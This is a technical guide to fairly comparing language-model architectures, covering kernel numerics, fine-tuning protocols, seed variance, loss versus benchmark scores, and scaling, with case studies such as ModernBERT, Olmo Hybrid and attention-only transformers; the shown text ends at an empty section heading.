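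A deterministic mode usually guarantees identical results only on the same kind of hardware. But *OPEN-1B* (2026) provides a tool that lets outsiders check any step of its pretraining run on Nvidia GPUs, CPUs or Apple computers.

Determinism helps a tester find the cause of a difference between two runs, because the runs then differ only where someone changed something. It doesn't make the arithmetic accurate, and FlashAttention-3 still failed when Chen and colleagues used deterministic training. It also doesn't replace running several seeds, because a fixed order of additions gives only one of many equally valid results.

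### Checking the software

The most direct check is to train the baseline with both FlashAttention and plain attention code. Suppose a new design exists only in plain code and reaches a loss of 2.48, while the baseline reaches 2.50 with FlashAttention. If the baseline reaches 2.49 in plain code, half of the apparent gain came from the software. The tester should compare the difference between kernels with the variation between seeds.

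This check can take a lot of compute. For Chen and colleagues, plain FP32 attention more than tripled the time per training step, while their optimized FP32 kernel increased it by 33%. A short run takes less compute but may miss the problem, which in their case appeared only after 25 billion tokens.

A cheaper check takes a saved model from late in training, runs real text through it and compares the kernel with an FP32 calculation on the same inputs. For a gradient g and its reference value g_ref, the relative error is

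‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the vector. The tester should calculate this for the outputs as well as the gradients. When Chen and colleagues ran a book through one layer, the output was off by only 0.2%, while the error in the query gradient was 101 times the size of the correct gradient. Real inputs are essential too. FlashAttention-3's median query-gradient error was 0.26% on a set of artificial test cases and 773% on inputs from the failing run.

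If the gradient norm suddenly rises, the tester can freeze the model and recompute only the backward pass of the suspect layers in FP32. In the failing run, doing this for two layers reduced the norm from 5,354 to 18, which showed that most of the gradient was numerical error. The largest attention scores are also worth recording during training, since in that run they had reached the thousands before the loss visibly worsened.

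The tester's log of software versions should also include the number formats and any build options, because two groups with the same version may be running different arithmetic. FlashAttention-2, for example, has an optional fix, off by default, for the combined scaling and subtraction step.

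## Fine-tuning and benchmark tests

Once both models are pretrained and the software is checked, the tester can compare them by validation loss, few-shot tests or fine-tuned tests. Validation loss needs no further training, and neither do few-shot tests, which put a few solved examples in the prompt. In a fine-tuned test, the tester trains each model further on examples of a task and then scores it on new ones. Fine-tuning is a second round of training, so its data, hyperparameters and seeds need as much care as those of pretraining.

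### What to match after pretraining

A fair comparison keeps the following the same for both models:

- the task splits, meaning which examples serve for training, for choosing settings (the validation set) and for the final score (the test set)
- the search grid, or at least its size if each model needs its own range of values
- the number of trials, and the number of seeds behind each reported score
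- the stopping rule, such as a fixed number of passes over the data or a halt once the validation score stops improving
- the prompt format, and the program that reads answers from the model's output
- the way of choosing the checkpoint, including how far the learning rate had fallen by then

The original GLUE results for ModernBERT did not meet these conditions. Warner and colleagues tried 48 settings per task for their own model (four learning rates, four weight decays and three training lengths) but copied the other models' scores from earlier papers. For three small tasks, they also started fine-tuning from a version of ModernBERT already trained on MNLI, a much larger task, and the paper doesn't mention whether DeBERTaV3 had the same advantage. The smaller ModernBERT beat DeBERTaV3 by 3.6 points on RTE and 2.7 on MRPC, two of those three tasks, but trailed it on four of the other five.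 Its narrow lead on the GLUE average therefore depends on RTE and MRPC. The paper's search tests were better matched, since the team fine-tuned every model on the same data and tried the same six learning rates for each.

The choice of checkpoint can also change the result. The smaller ModernBERT is an average of four checkpoints, the last one and the three that did best on a selection of tests. ModernBERT's recipe keeps the learning rate high until near the end of pretraining, so a checkpoint from the middle of the run usually scores lower than it would if the learning rate had been reduced first. Antoun and colleagues therefore trained each intermediate checkpoint of their French ModernBERTs on another 50 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero, before they tested it. Later training on longer texts raised the two models' question-answering scores by 0.3 and 1.1 points, as much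 as many architecture papers claim for a new design.

### ModernBERT's failed runs

For the French comparison, Antoun and colleagues used the same task splits for every model, tuned the settings for each model and task, and reported the average of five seeds with the best setting. The two older models' scores match those in *CamemBERT 2.0* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2024) to the last digit, so the team probably reused them. For question answering, the search for the older models covered 12 combinations of three learning rates, two batch sizes, and training with or without learning-rate warmup. The later paper doesn't list the settings tried for ModernBERT, so it is unclear whether the searches were equal.

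Several ModernBERT runs failed to converge on question answering, while all runs of the older models converged. ModernBERT was also more sensitive to the learning rate. The paper doesn't report how many runs failed or which settings they used.

ModernBERT's five question-answering scores had a spread of only 0.35 points, so the published average probably includes no failed run. If four runs had scored 81.3 and a failed one 10, the average would have been 67 and the standard deviation 32. Either the failures happened at settings that the search rejected, or the team left them out.

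Failures at settings the search rejects are tuning problems. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), every unstable LoRA run used the highest learning rate in the search, and larger models became unstable first. A tester should report such failures because they show how narrow the usable range is. The average for the best setting should include only runs at that setting, counting any that failed, because someone who fine-tunes the model once may also get a failed run.

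The effect of such failures depends on whether the user notices them. If a share f of runs fails and the user restarts each failed run, a success takes 1/(1 − f) runs on average, or 1.25 runs when 20% fail. The user then loses time but no accuracy. An automated system that keeps the model from every run, failed or not, loses accuracy, so the average over all runs better describes its results. A tester can report this average, the average over successful runs and the number of failures, but should define failure before seeing the scores and apply the same definition to both models.

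In the French comparison, DeBERTaV3 led ModernBERT by 1.7 points on question answering after the search over fine-tuning settings. If the team had used a single default setting instead, the result would have depended on which one they picked. The lead could have been tens of points if ModernBERT had failed at that setting, and readers might have blamed the architecture. It could also have shrunk or even reversed if the setting had suited ModernBERT.

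Any default fine-tuning recipe favours some models over others, because recipes differ widely between models. Published learning rates are 0.00001 to 0.00003 for RoBERTa and 0.0001 for ELECTRA, an older model that also learned by detecting replaced tokens. For the smaller English ModernBERT, Warner and colleagues found that 0.00008 worked best on four of the eight GLUE tasks. This was the highest value they tried, so a higher one might have been better. The search grid for the older French models stopped at 0.00007. If the French team reused that grid for ModernBERT, they may have missed better settings.

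### Choosing settings on the test set

The answers for GLUE's test sets are secret, so researchers often choose settings on the public development set and then report the score on that same set. Warner and colleagues also reported development-set scores. A score chosen this way tends to be too high, because the winning setting looked best partly through luck on those examples.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology measured the effect of tuning hyperparameters on the test set in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They tested eight models on each of five benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they split the data 30 times, and on each split they trained the model once with each of 30 random hyperparameter settings. They then chose the setting with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, and compared the two on the test set. In total, they trained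 36,000 models.

| Benchmark | Rise in accuracy from tuning on the test set (points) | Standard deviation between repetitions | Pairs that swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (artificial signals) | 0.7–1.6 | 1.8–2.5 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 1.3–2.8 | 1.8–2.7 | 0 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.0–1.6 | 1.2–1.4 | 1 |
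| CoLA (grammar) | 0.2–0.9 | 0.8–1.0 | 1 |

Tuning on the test set raised accuracy for all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, but in 35 of them the rise was smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions. This comparison slightly understates the problem, because the standard deviation includes the effect of new data splits, which a benchmark with a fixed test set doesn't have. Averaging over many runs also reduces random variation but doesn't remove the rise from tuning on the test set.

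The rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set. They changed much more when only one model was, and 18 of the 40 then overtook a rival. On RTE, for example, RoBERTa led a small DeBERTaV3 by 73.6 to 73.1 when both were tuned on validation data. Tuning only DeBERTaV3 on the test set raised its score to 74.7 and put it ahead. When both were tuned on the test set, RoBERTa led again, by 74.9 to 74.7.

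Treating the two models differently distorts a comparison of architectures more than tuning both on the test set. But tuning on the test set could still change which model ranks higher, because the two pairs that swapped ranks were only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, and many claimed architectural gains are no larger. The experiments used random search, and a search that learns from earlier test scores could inflate the results more. Setting aside part of the training data for validation avoids the problem without extra runs.

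### Variation between fine-tuning runs

Published scores often come with a sampling error, which shows how much a score might change with a different set of questions. It doesn't include the variation from training the model again. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that this variation can be larger than the sampling error. They fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences between versions of their training data. Then they trained one version of a 36-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed.

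| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The test had 1,000 questions, and they give a sampling error of ±3.4 points. They describe the training variation as roughly twice as large, apparently comparing 3.4 with the 7.7 points between the best and worst runs. Comparing standard deviations is fairer. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, as is usual, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.7, while the standard deviation across the three runs is 4.4. Three runs give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7, but even the lower end is above 1.7.

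If the two sources are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(1.7² + 4.4²) = 4.7. Even an unlimited number of questions would reduce this only to 4.4, so a tester with this much variation between training runs should add runs before adding questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would have needed about 11 seeds per version to confirm their largest single difference, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm a difference of 3.2 points.

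Two of the three runs were almost equal, so the spread may come from an occasional failure, as with ModernBERT. The weak run left out the requested answer line far more often, which may explain part of its lower score. Other setups vary much less. In the French comparison, the spread between fine-tuning seeds was always below one point on question answering, finding names and text classification. Because the spread differs between setups, each project has to measure its own.

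One difference between the Greek training methods did appear across many runs. Six models trained only on examples with written-out reasoning averaged 73.6, compared with 66.7 for nine models that had a second stage of training on ordinary conversations. A permutation test, which checks how often randomly regrouping the runs produces a gap at least this large, gave a p-value of 0.0008. However, the runs also used different versions of the training data. Comparing only runs with the same version raised the p-value to 0.125, partly because few such comparisons were possible.

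The prompt and the scoring program can also create differences in scores. An early version of the Greek scoring program took the last option mentioned in a response as the answer, so a model could lose the point if it gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. In one test, this error gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points.

On commonsense questions, all 12 fine-tuned versions seemed to get worse, by 3.0 points. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated 300 of the questions and asked for a single-letter answer, the fine-tuned model scored 1.7 points higher than the original. On logic questions, the same format lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A tester should therefore choose a format for each task in advance, check some scored answers by hand, and report how many answers the scoring program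 could not read.

### When validation loss misleads

Validation loss avoids these problems with prompts and answer formats, but a small rise in loss can accompany a large drop in task scores. Zhao and colleagues report both validation loss and accuracy for six of the designs in their survey, with accuracy averaged over the survey's twelve benchmarks.

| Design | Validation loss | Change in loss | Accuracy | Change in points |
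|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.489 | – | 48.3% | – |
| QK-Norm | 2.477 | −0.5% | 48.8% | +0.5 |
| Softpick | 2.481 | −0.3% | 49.2% | +0.9 |
| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 | +2.4% | 32.2% | −16.1 |
| SSMax | 2.563 | +3.0% | 42.1% | −6.2 |
| Attention residuals | 2.817 | +13.2% | 42.2% | −6.1 |

SSMax and attention residuals have almost the same accuracy, although their losses differ widely. Zhao and colleagues consider the drops in accuracy for attention residuals and LayerScale consistent with their higher losses, and see a mismatch between accuracy and loss only for sigmoid attention and SSMax.

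Ranking by loss would have correctly shown that both designs were worse than the baseline, but it would have badly understated how much worse. Their argument that it would have placed the two designs near the baseline is therefore only partly right. Sigmoid attention raised the loss by 0.058, which is about five times the improvement from QK-Norm and means a 6% higher perplexity. At the rate seen for attention residuals, that increase would lower accuracy by only about one point.

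The loss can change very little when a model loses a specific ability, because it averages over all tokens. Suppose that 2% of tokens can be predicted only by finding a particular earlier word, and that a change to attention lowers the geometric mean probability of these tokens from 0.5 to 0.05. The loss rises by only 0.02 × ln 10 ≈ 0.046, although the model has almost lost the ability to find those earlier words.

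Zhao and colleagues suggest that sigmoid attention may be too diffuse because it weights each token independently. In ordinary attention, the weights must add up to one, which they say helps the model concentrate on a single token. They point to LAMBADA, a test in which the missing word often depends on an earlier part of the passage. With sigmoid attention, accuracy on it fell from 42% to nearly zero. They believe that SSMax and differential attention also weaken this concentration, while QK-Norm, Selective Attention and Softpick preserve it.

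The numbers only partly support this explanation. LAMBADA is one of twelve benchmarks, so its collapse accounts for 3.5 of the 16 points. The other eleven must have fallen by about 14 points on average, not the 3 to 8 points given in the paper's text. Most of the benchmarks offer two to four answers per question, and guessing would average about 31% or 32% across all twelve. The model with sigmoid attention therefore scored close to the guessing level overall, a larger drop than a problem with looking up single words would be expected to cause.

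SSMax fits the explanation even less well. According to the paper, it multiplies the attention scores by about 8 at the start of training, and larger scores make attention more concentrated. An average drop of 6.2 points is also inconsistent with the drops of 1.4 to 2.5 points given in the text for nearly every benchmark.

Text length could be another cause. Sigmoid attention divides its weights by the sequence length n, and SSMax multiplies its scores by log n. The training and validation texts always had 1,024 tokens, while many benchmark questions are much shorter. If the program used the actual length of each question, a 128-token question would make sigmoid attention's output about eight times as large as in training and SSMax's scores 30% smaller. This would explain why both models had a nearly normal loss but did badly on the benchmarks, and why sigmoid attention did worse.

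Softpick also depends on n and still improved, but it uses n only to set a small threshold, which would rise from 0.001 to 0.008. The survey doesn't test the length explanation, but a tester could do so without retraining by measuring the loss on 128-token texts or by keeping n at 1,024 during the benchmarks.

### Loss, few-shot scores or fine-tuned scores

Validation loss is best for detecting small differences between similar models, and for comparing many sizes or training lengths. The models must share a tokenizer and training objective, which rules out comparing DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT by loss. If a new design changes how attention weighs or combines tokens, the tester should also run benchmarks, including some with texts much shorter or longer than those in training.

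Few-shot scores need no fine-tuning and suit models that people will use through prompts, but they are informative only where the baseline clearly beats guessing. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, the baseline scored about 27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so that benchmark could hardly show whether a change had made the model worse.

Fine-tuned scores suit encoders and other models that users will train further, but they take the most work to produce. A search over 12 settings followed by five new seeds needs 17 runs for each model and task, or 170 for two models on five tasks. Fine-tuning can also hide differences from pretraining, as the experiments with diverse French text suggest. Training only a small output head on the frozen model is an additional check that takes little compute.

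## Repeating the test at other sizes and training lengths

A comparison at one model size and token budget shows which design is better at that size and budget. People who might adopt the new design usually want to train larger models, and for longer, than a tester can afford. The gain may grow, shrink or reverse at that scale, so the tester needs results from several model sizes and token budgets.

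### How a gain changes with scale

Suppose the baseline's loss after compute C is E + aC^(−γ), and the new design has the same compute multiplier m at every budget. The gap in loss is then

gap = aC^(−γ) × (1 − m^(−γ))

The first factor is the part of the loss that more compute could still remove. With m = 1.25 and γ = 0.1, the gap is 2.2% of that part. If the removable loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the gap falls from 0.022 to 0.011, even though the new design saves as much compute as before. To find out whether an advantage is fading, the tester has to compare compute multipliers instead of losses.

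*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* made this comparison with models of up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Testing only at the higher loss would have badly understated the transformer's advantage. By contrast, undoing four later improvements to the transformer increased the compute needed by about the same factor at every size.

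Differences between architectures can also narrow with more training. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) measured how closely image models match the brain's visual cortex. After little pretraining, a recurrent convolutional network was well ahead of vision transformers, but the gap narrowed with more pretraining and transformers could overtake it. Other designs help only after long training. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) advises against using its Keel design when training data is limited.

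### The survey's 3-billion-parameter runs

Zhao and colleagues repeated part of their survey with models of 3 billion parameters. They tried 13 configurations, the baseline and 12 of the 19 changes, with the same recipe and 23 billion tokens as before. Ten finished, and the other three diverged, meaning training broke down and produced invalid numbers. The table shows the accuracy of each change that finished, minus the baseline's accuracy.

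| Change | 1.2 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm + GeGLU (another feed-forward function) | +0.003 | +0.017 |
| QK-Norm | +0.005 | +0.014 |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | +0.002 | +0.012 |
| Selective Attention | +0.004 | +0.011 |
| Sandwich Norm | +0.005 | +0.010 |
| Softpick | +0.009 | +0.010 |
| ReLU² | +0.005 | +0.009 |
| Attention residuals | −0.061 | −0.067 |
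| Sigmoid attention | −0.161 | −0.180 |

Every effect in the table had the same sign at both sizes, but the order of the gains changed. Softpick dropped from first to sixth because the other gains grew while its own stayed the same. The rank correlation between the two sizes is −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven designs.

These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's title, which states that most modifications do not transfer. All seven candidate gains stayed positive, including two that had been within the noise at the smaller size. The smallest gain at 3 billion parameters would have a z-score above 4 if measured against the smaller model's noise floor of 0.0021, which is enough to pass the paper's corrected test. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that the gains pass, because they have no noise floor for the larger size.

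All seven gains also depend on one baseline run, so an unlucky baseline would raise them all. If the baseline and the seven changes were equally good, the baseline would still come last one time in eight. The size of the gap is stronger evidence than the ranking. The seven scores average 0.5107 with a standard deviation of 0.0028, and the baseline scored 0.4989. A t-test of that one run against the seven gives a p-value of about 0.007, assuming all eight designs vary equally between seeds.

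Bad luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result, but it could account for much of the increase. The average gain of the seven rose from 0.005 to 0.012, even though gains selected because they looked good usually shrink in a retest. If the baseline run came out 0.005 too low, the true gains would range from 0.004 to 0.012.

The larger models also trained on fewer tokens relative to their size. Both sizes trained on 23 billion tokens, which is about 19 tokens per parameter for the smaller models and fewer than 8 for the larger ones. A change that mainly speeds up early learning could therefore look better at 3 billion parameters, even if size itself made no difference. Training the larger models at the same ratio as the smaller ones would have taken about 57 billion tokens.

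### When a run diverges

Of the three designs that diverged, SSMax and hyper-connections had already done much worse than the baseline at the smaller size. The third, HybridNorm, had been one of the two designs whose gains passed the paper's corrected test. Zhao and colleagues trained it with three seeds at 3 billion parameters. All three runs diverged between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of 44,000, soon after the learning rate peaked, so the failure is repeatable under this recipe.

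The cause is less clear. HybridNorm normalizes the vectors after the feed-forward part's residual connection, and Zhao and colleagues blame the known tendency of such designs to become unstable with depth. The larger model has 28 layers instead of 24, but its vectors are also 50% wider, and *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* warns that width can cause instability too. The size of the gradients stayed in the baseline's normal range until shortly before each collapse. The team did not repeat the failed runs on other hardware, so a numerical fault remains possible.

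The survey's version of HybridNorm also differs from the published one because it normalizes only the input to attention. In *HybridNorm*, Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) normalize the queries, keys and values inside attention, and based on their analysis they credit this step with making training more stable. Their main models had 16 layers. At 1.2 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, HybridNorm raised their benchmark average from 62.99 to 63.25, and a variant with a special first layer raised it to 64.15.

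Stability also depends on the training settings, because any design diverges if the learning rate is high enough. In *Screening Is Enough* (2026), ordinary transformers diverged at a learning rate of 1, and QK-Norm prevented this only when combined with another normalization. *Transforming Rank* (2026) trained small image classifiers that normalize after the residual connection. As the networks got deeper, the highest stable learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.00003, but networks of every depth trained at a low enough rate. With larger initial weights, however, the deepest networks failed at every rate tried. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) found that a lower learning rate or a larger batch let deeper networks train, while a longer warmup barely helped.

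Zhao and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0003 for both sizes, although many recipes lower it as models grow. Their result counts against the claim that HybridNorm can be added to an existing recipe without other changes, but it doesn't show that the design is worse than the baseline when both have suitable settings. They acknowledge that a different recipe might stabilize the failed designs, but argue that tuning each one would bring back the unequal treatment they wanted to avoid. Tuning each design separately with the same budget would meet that objection.

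Even a small learning-rate search would have helped. HybridNorm failed within the first 8% of training, so 5,000 steps would have been enough to show whether a lower rate avoided that failure. Trying three lower rates for that long would have taken about a third of one full run. If one had worked, the team could have trained both HybridNorm and the baseline to the end at that rate. But short trials can't rule out later failures like that of the model with hyper-connections, which diverged at step 18,300.

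As with failed fine-tuning runs, a tester should report how many pretraining runs diverged, the step at which each one failed, and the learning rates tried.

### Transformers without feed-forward layers

In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger change at several training lengths: removing the feed-forward part from every layer. They compared their main attention-only model, which has 20 layers and 24 million parameters, with three standard transformers, each matched to it on a different quantity. They trained all four models on 105 billion tokens, mostly synthetic text with written-out reasoning.

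| Matched quantity | Standard transformer | How much lower its loss was |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 layers, 24 million parameters | 0.0055 |
| Training FLOPs | 9 layers, 43 million parameters | 0.263 |
| Layers | 20 layers, 87 million parameters | 0.470 |

With the same number of parameters, the two designs perform almost equally well, but the attention-only model needs about twice the compute per token. It could suit a device with little memory, but the standard transformer is clearly better when compute is the limit.

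The paper calls the gap of 0.0055 highly reproducible because two pairs of runs with matching seeds gave gaps of 0.0055 and 0.0054. In a third pair, the standard model became unstable near the end and finished 0.049 behind the attention-only model. With only that seed, the attention-only model would have appeared better by a wide margin.

The third pair is still informative, although it makes sense to leave out its unstable run when estimating what a healthy model learns. The published averages imply that the pair's attention-only model finished at 2.0646, almost the same as the 2.0650 average of the two healthy standard runs. The unstable run had stayed within 0.002 of another standard run for the first 99,000 steps. Without the instability, the third pair would probably have shown almost no gap. The true gap could therefore be smaller than 0.0055, and the close agreement of the first two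 pairs is partly luck.

The standard model's lead shrank with longer training. Ndubuaku and colleagues trained separate models for each token budget and tuned the learning rate for each combination of architecture and optimizer. They used AdamW and also Muon, which evens out the size of each update across directions.

| Tokens | Optimizer | Attention only | Standard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Muon | 2.245 | 2.216 | 0.029 |
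| 5 billion | AdamW | 2.267 | 2.199 | 0.068 |
| 30 billion | Muon | 2.1126 | 2.0933 | 0.0193 |
| 30 billion | AdamW | 2.1103 | 2.0950 | 0.0153 |

After 5 billion tokens, the attention-only model did better with Muon, by 0.022, and the standard model did better with AdamW, by 0.017. A study that used only AdamW would have found a gap between the designs more than twice as large as a study that used only Muon. After 30 billion tokens, each design did better with the other optimizer, but only by about 0.002, close to the noise floor of 0.0015. Short runs can therefore mislead a tester about which optimizer suits which design, even after careful tuning.

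The paper reports that the gap fell from 0.046 to 0.019 and then 0.0055 as training lengthened. But the 0.046 figure comes from training each design with its better optimizer, while the 0.019 figure uses Muon for both. With Muon throughout, the gap falls from 0.029 to 0.019 to 0.0055, a slower but still clear decline. Wen and colleagues found that the advantages of the new optimizers they studied also shrank as models grew.

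The gap shrank with longer training but not with larger models. When every size was trained on 31.5 billion tokens, the attention-only design was ahead at the smallest size, where the other design had only two layers. It was about 0.02 behind at sizes from 16 to 57 million parameters, not counting the embedding table. Nobody has tested whether longer training would also close the gap in larger models.

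The training lengths are also extreme. Even 5 billion tokens is about 200 per parameter for the main model, and 105 billion is over 4,000. The gap also varied with the text. After 31.5 billion tokens, it was 0.040 on educational web pages, about twice as large as on the synthetic text. This fits the study's finding that attention-only models do worst where the context offers few clues and they must rely on stored knowledge.

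### Olmo Hybrid

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, report one of the largest comparisons of this kind. The Allen Institute for AI had already trained Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters. For Olmo Hybrid, the team replaced three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer with a memory of fixed size. For each token, the layer updates a matrix S and reads from it:

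S ← αS(I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ

output = Sq

Here q, k and v are the token's query, key and value, α makes older contents fade, and β controls how strongly the layer changes what it stored under k.

The two models have the same number of layers, nearly the same parameter count (7.0 against 6.8 billion) and similar training speed. Both trained on about 6 trillion tokens, with most hyperparameters the same. But several things differed:

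- Olmo Hybrid used an improved mix of training text, taken from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.
- Its learning rate followed a different schedule, though the two were close for most of training.
- It had 30 heads per layer instead of 32, and narrower vectors.
- Its training moved to newer GPUs about halfway through.
- In the second stage, called mid-training, it used twice the batch size and more strictly filtered text, and the team merged two separate runs.

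Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and matched its MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer. The 35% figure is more reliable, since MMLU scores can jump by several points between checkpoints. The table shows Olmo Hybrid's lead in points after each stage.

| Stage | Math | Code | Multiple choice, science | Multiple choice, other | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
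| Pretraining | +3.7 | −2.5 | +3.4 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| Mid-training | +1.4 | +0.8 | +3.6 | +3.1 | +2.3 |
| Long-text training | +0.5 | +1.5 | +3.8 | +2.2 | +0.4 |

The lead in math almost disappeared with further training, but the lead on science questions held. A tester who stopped after pretraining would have drawn the wrong conclusion about code. The paper also highlights a gain of 14.1 points at a length of 64,000 tokens on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts. That figure includes the effect of a change in how the model handles token positions, and the gain was 6.0 points when both models handled them the same way.

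The large comparison can't separate the architecture from the better text, and it includes only one pretraining run per design. Merrill and colleagues therefore also trained smaller models on identical data, at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They fitted the losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. If E and A were equal, the hybrid would need (83.7/94.9)^(1/0.22) ≈ 57% of the transformer's tokens to reach the same loss. This supports the view that the architecture caused much of the gain at 7 billion parameters.

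Predictions for larger budgets are much less certain. At 10²² FLOPs, the hybrid's predicted loss from the fitted curves is 0.042 lower, with an interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the predicted loss was off by about 0.03, as much as the difference between the two 7-billion-parameter models. The intervals may also be too narrow, because each architecture's 35 data points come from only seven runs, and points from the same run are not independent.

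Among the small models, a ranking can also reverse as size increases. A hybrid with Mamba2, another recurrent layer, beat the transformer at all six sizes up to 760 million parameters, by 0.009 to 0.029 bits per byte, but was 0.016 worse at 1 billion. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid stayed ahead throughout, though its lead fell from 0.078 at the smallest size to 0.013 at the largest. The team matched the number and width of layers instead of the parameter count, so these sizes are only labels. The hybrid labelled 760 million has 948 million parameters. This mismatch is one reason to trust the fitted curves more than the comparisons at a single size.

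Merrill and colleagues also compare Olmo Hybrid with other groups' models, which were trained on 2 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. Falcon H1, for example, is a hybrid of similar size trained on twice as many tokens as Olmo Hybrid. It scored 65.7 on math, while Olmo Hybrid scored 55.1. The researchers point out that such comparisons can't show which architecture is better.

### Dividing a fixed budget

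If a tester keeps tokens per parameter constant, doubling the model size quadruples the compute. Suppose training a model with 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens takes one unit of compute, and the tester has 100 units to compare two designs. A run with 1.2 billion parameters and 24 billion tokens takes 16 units, so three seeds per design at that one setting would use nearly the whole budget. The following plan uses about the same amount of compute.

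| Purpose | Parameters | Tokens | Runs per design | Cost for both designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate search | 300 million | 6 billion | 4 | 8 |
| Seeds | 300 million | 6 billion | 5 | 10 |
| Longer training | 300 million | 24 billion | 2 | 16 |
| Middle size | 600 million | 12 billion | 3 | 24 |
| Learning-rate check, first 10% of training | 1.2 billion | 2.4 billion | 3 | 10 |
| Largest size | 1.2 billion | 24 billion | 1 | 32 |

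This plan measures seed noise where runs take little compute, tests size and training length separately, and catches some divergences before the compute-heavy runs begin. Its weakness is that it includes only one pair of runs at the largest size. If the claim concerns one particular size, repeated runs at that size are more useful than a trend across sizes.

Measuring a trend across sizes takes more seeds than measuring the gain at one size. With n seeds per design at each size and a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the standard error of one gain is σ√(2/n). The standard error of the change in the gain between two sizes is 2σ/√n, so measuring the change as precisely as a single gain takes twice as many seeds at each size. If the budget is too small for this, the tester can still check whether the gain reverses, but shouldn't rank small gains by how well they scale.

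Merrill and colleagues reduced the compute needed to test several training lengths. They did one long training run per model size. At each of five token budgets, they lowered the learning rate to zero over a short stretch, saved the model, and raised the rate again. Separate runs at 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 times a base budget would use 15.5 times that budget in total, while one long run uses about 8 times. All five results share a seed, so the tester still needs a second run with a different seed to measure noise.

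The tester should use the smaller runs to predict the gap at the largest size and write the prediction down before training there. Ndubuaku and colleagues similarly predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 before training on web text, then measured 0.040. If the measured gap falls outside the predicted range, a second seed at the largest size is the best use of any remaining compute.

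## Deciding what a failed reproduction shows

When a retest finds no gain, it can be hard to tell whether the architecture or the reproduction failed. Groups disagree, for example, about attention residuals and hyper-connections. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, attention residuals scored 6.1 points below the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, and hyper-connections scored 2.0 points below. The original papers had reported clear gains for both designs, and another group also found gains for both in July 2026.

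### The two designs and their original claims

Both designs change the residual connection. In an ordinary transformer, the input to each attention or feed-forward part is a plain sum:

h_l = v_0 + v_1 + … + v_(l−1)

Here v_0 is the token's starting vector and v_i is the output of part i. The sum grows with depth, so each new output makes up a smaller share of it. At Moonshot AI, the Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced the equal weights with learned ones:

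h_l = Σ α_i v_i

α_i = e^(w_l · norm(v_i)) / Σ_j e^(w_l · norm(v_j))

Each part learns one vector w_l, called its query, and gives more weight to earlier outputs that match it. This is attention over the model's depth instead of over the text. The weights add up to one, so the part receives a weighted average of those outputs. Raschka explains in *attention residuals* that the queries start at zero, which initially gives all earlier outputs equal weight.

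This full version must keep every earlier output in memory. A block version groups the parts into about eight blocks, adds up the outputs within each block as usual, and attends only over the block totals. The Kimi Team reported that the block version matched the loss of a baseline trained with 1.25 times as much compute. Attention residuals also improved scores on every benchmark tested with a 48-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (3 billion active per token) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

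Hyper-connections come from ByteDance. Instead of one vector per token, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, carry n vectors, or streams, through the model. With the streams as the rows of a matrix H, each part f computes:

input = aᵀH

H ← RᵀH + b f(input)

The weights in *a* combine the streams into one input, those in *R* mix the streams with each other, and those in *b* set how much of the output each stream receives. All these weights start at values that make the model equivalent to an ordinary transformer. In the dynamic version, they also depend on the token.

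With four streams and 500 billion training tokens, a dense model (one without experts) with 1.2 billion parameters had a validation loss of 2.781, compared with 2.811 for the baseline, and an average accuracy of 63.8%, compared with 62.5%. At 7 billion parameters, the loss was 2.559, compared with 2.581. A mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters learned 1.8 times as fast as its baseline. With only one stream, the smaller dense model did slightly worse than the baseline, so the gain depends on having several streams.

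### The July 2026 comparison

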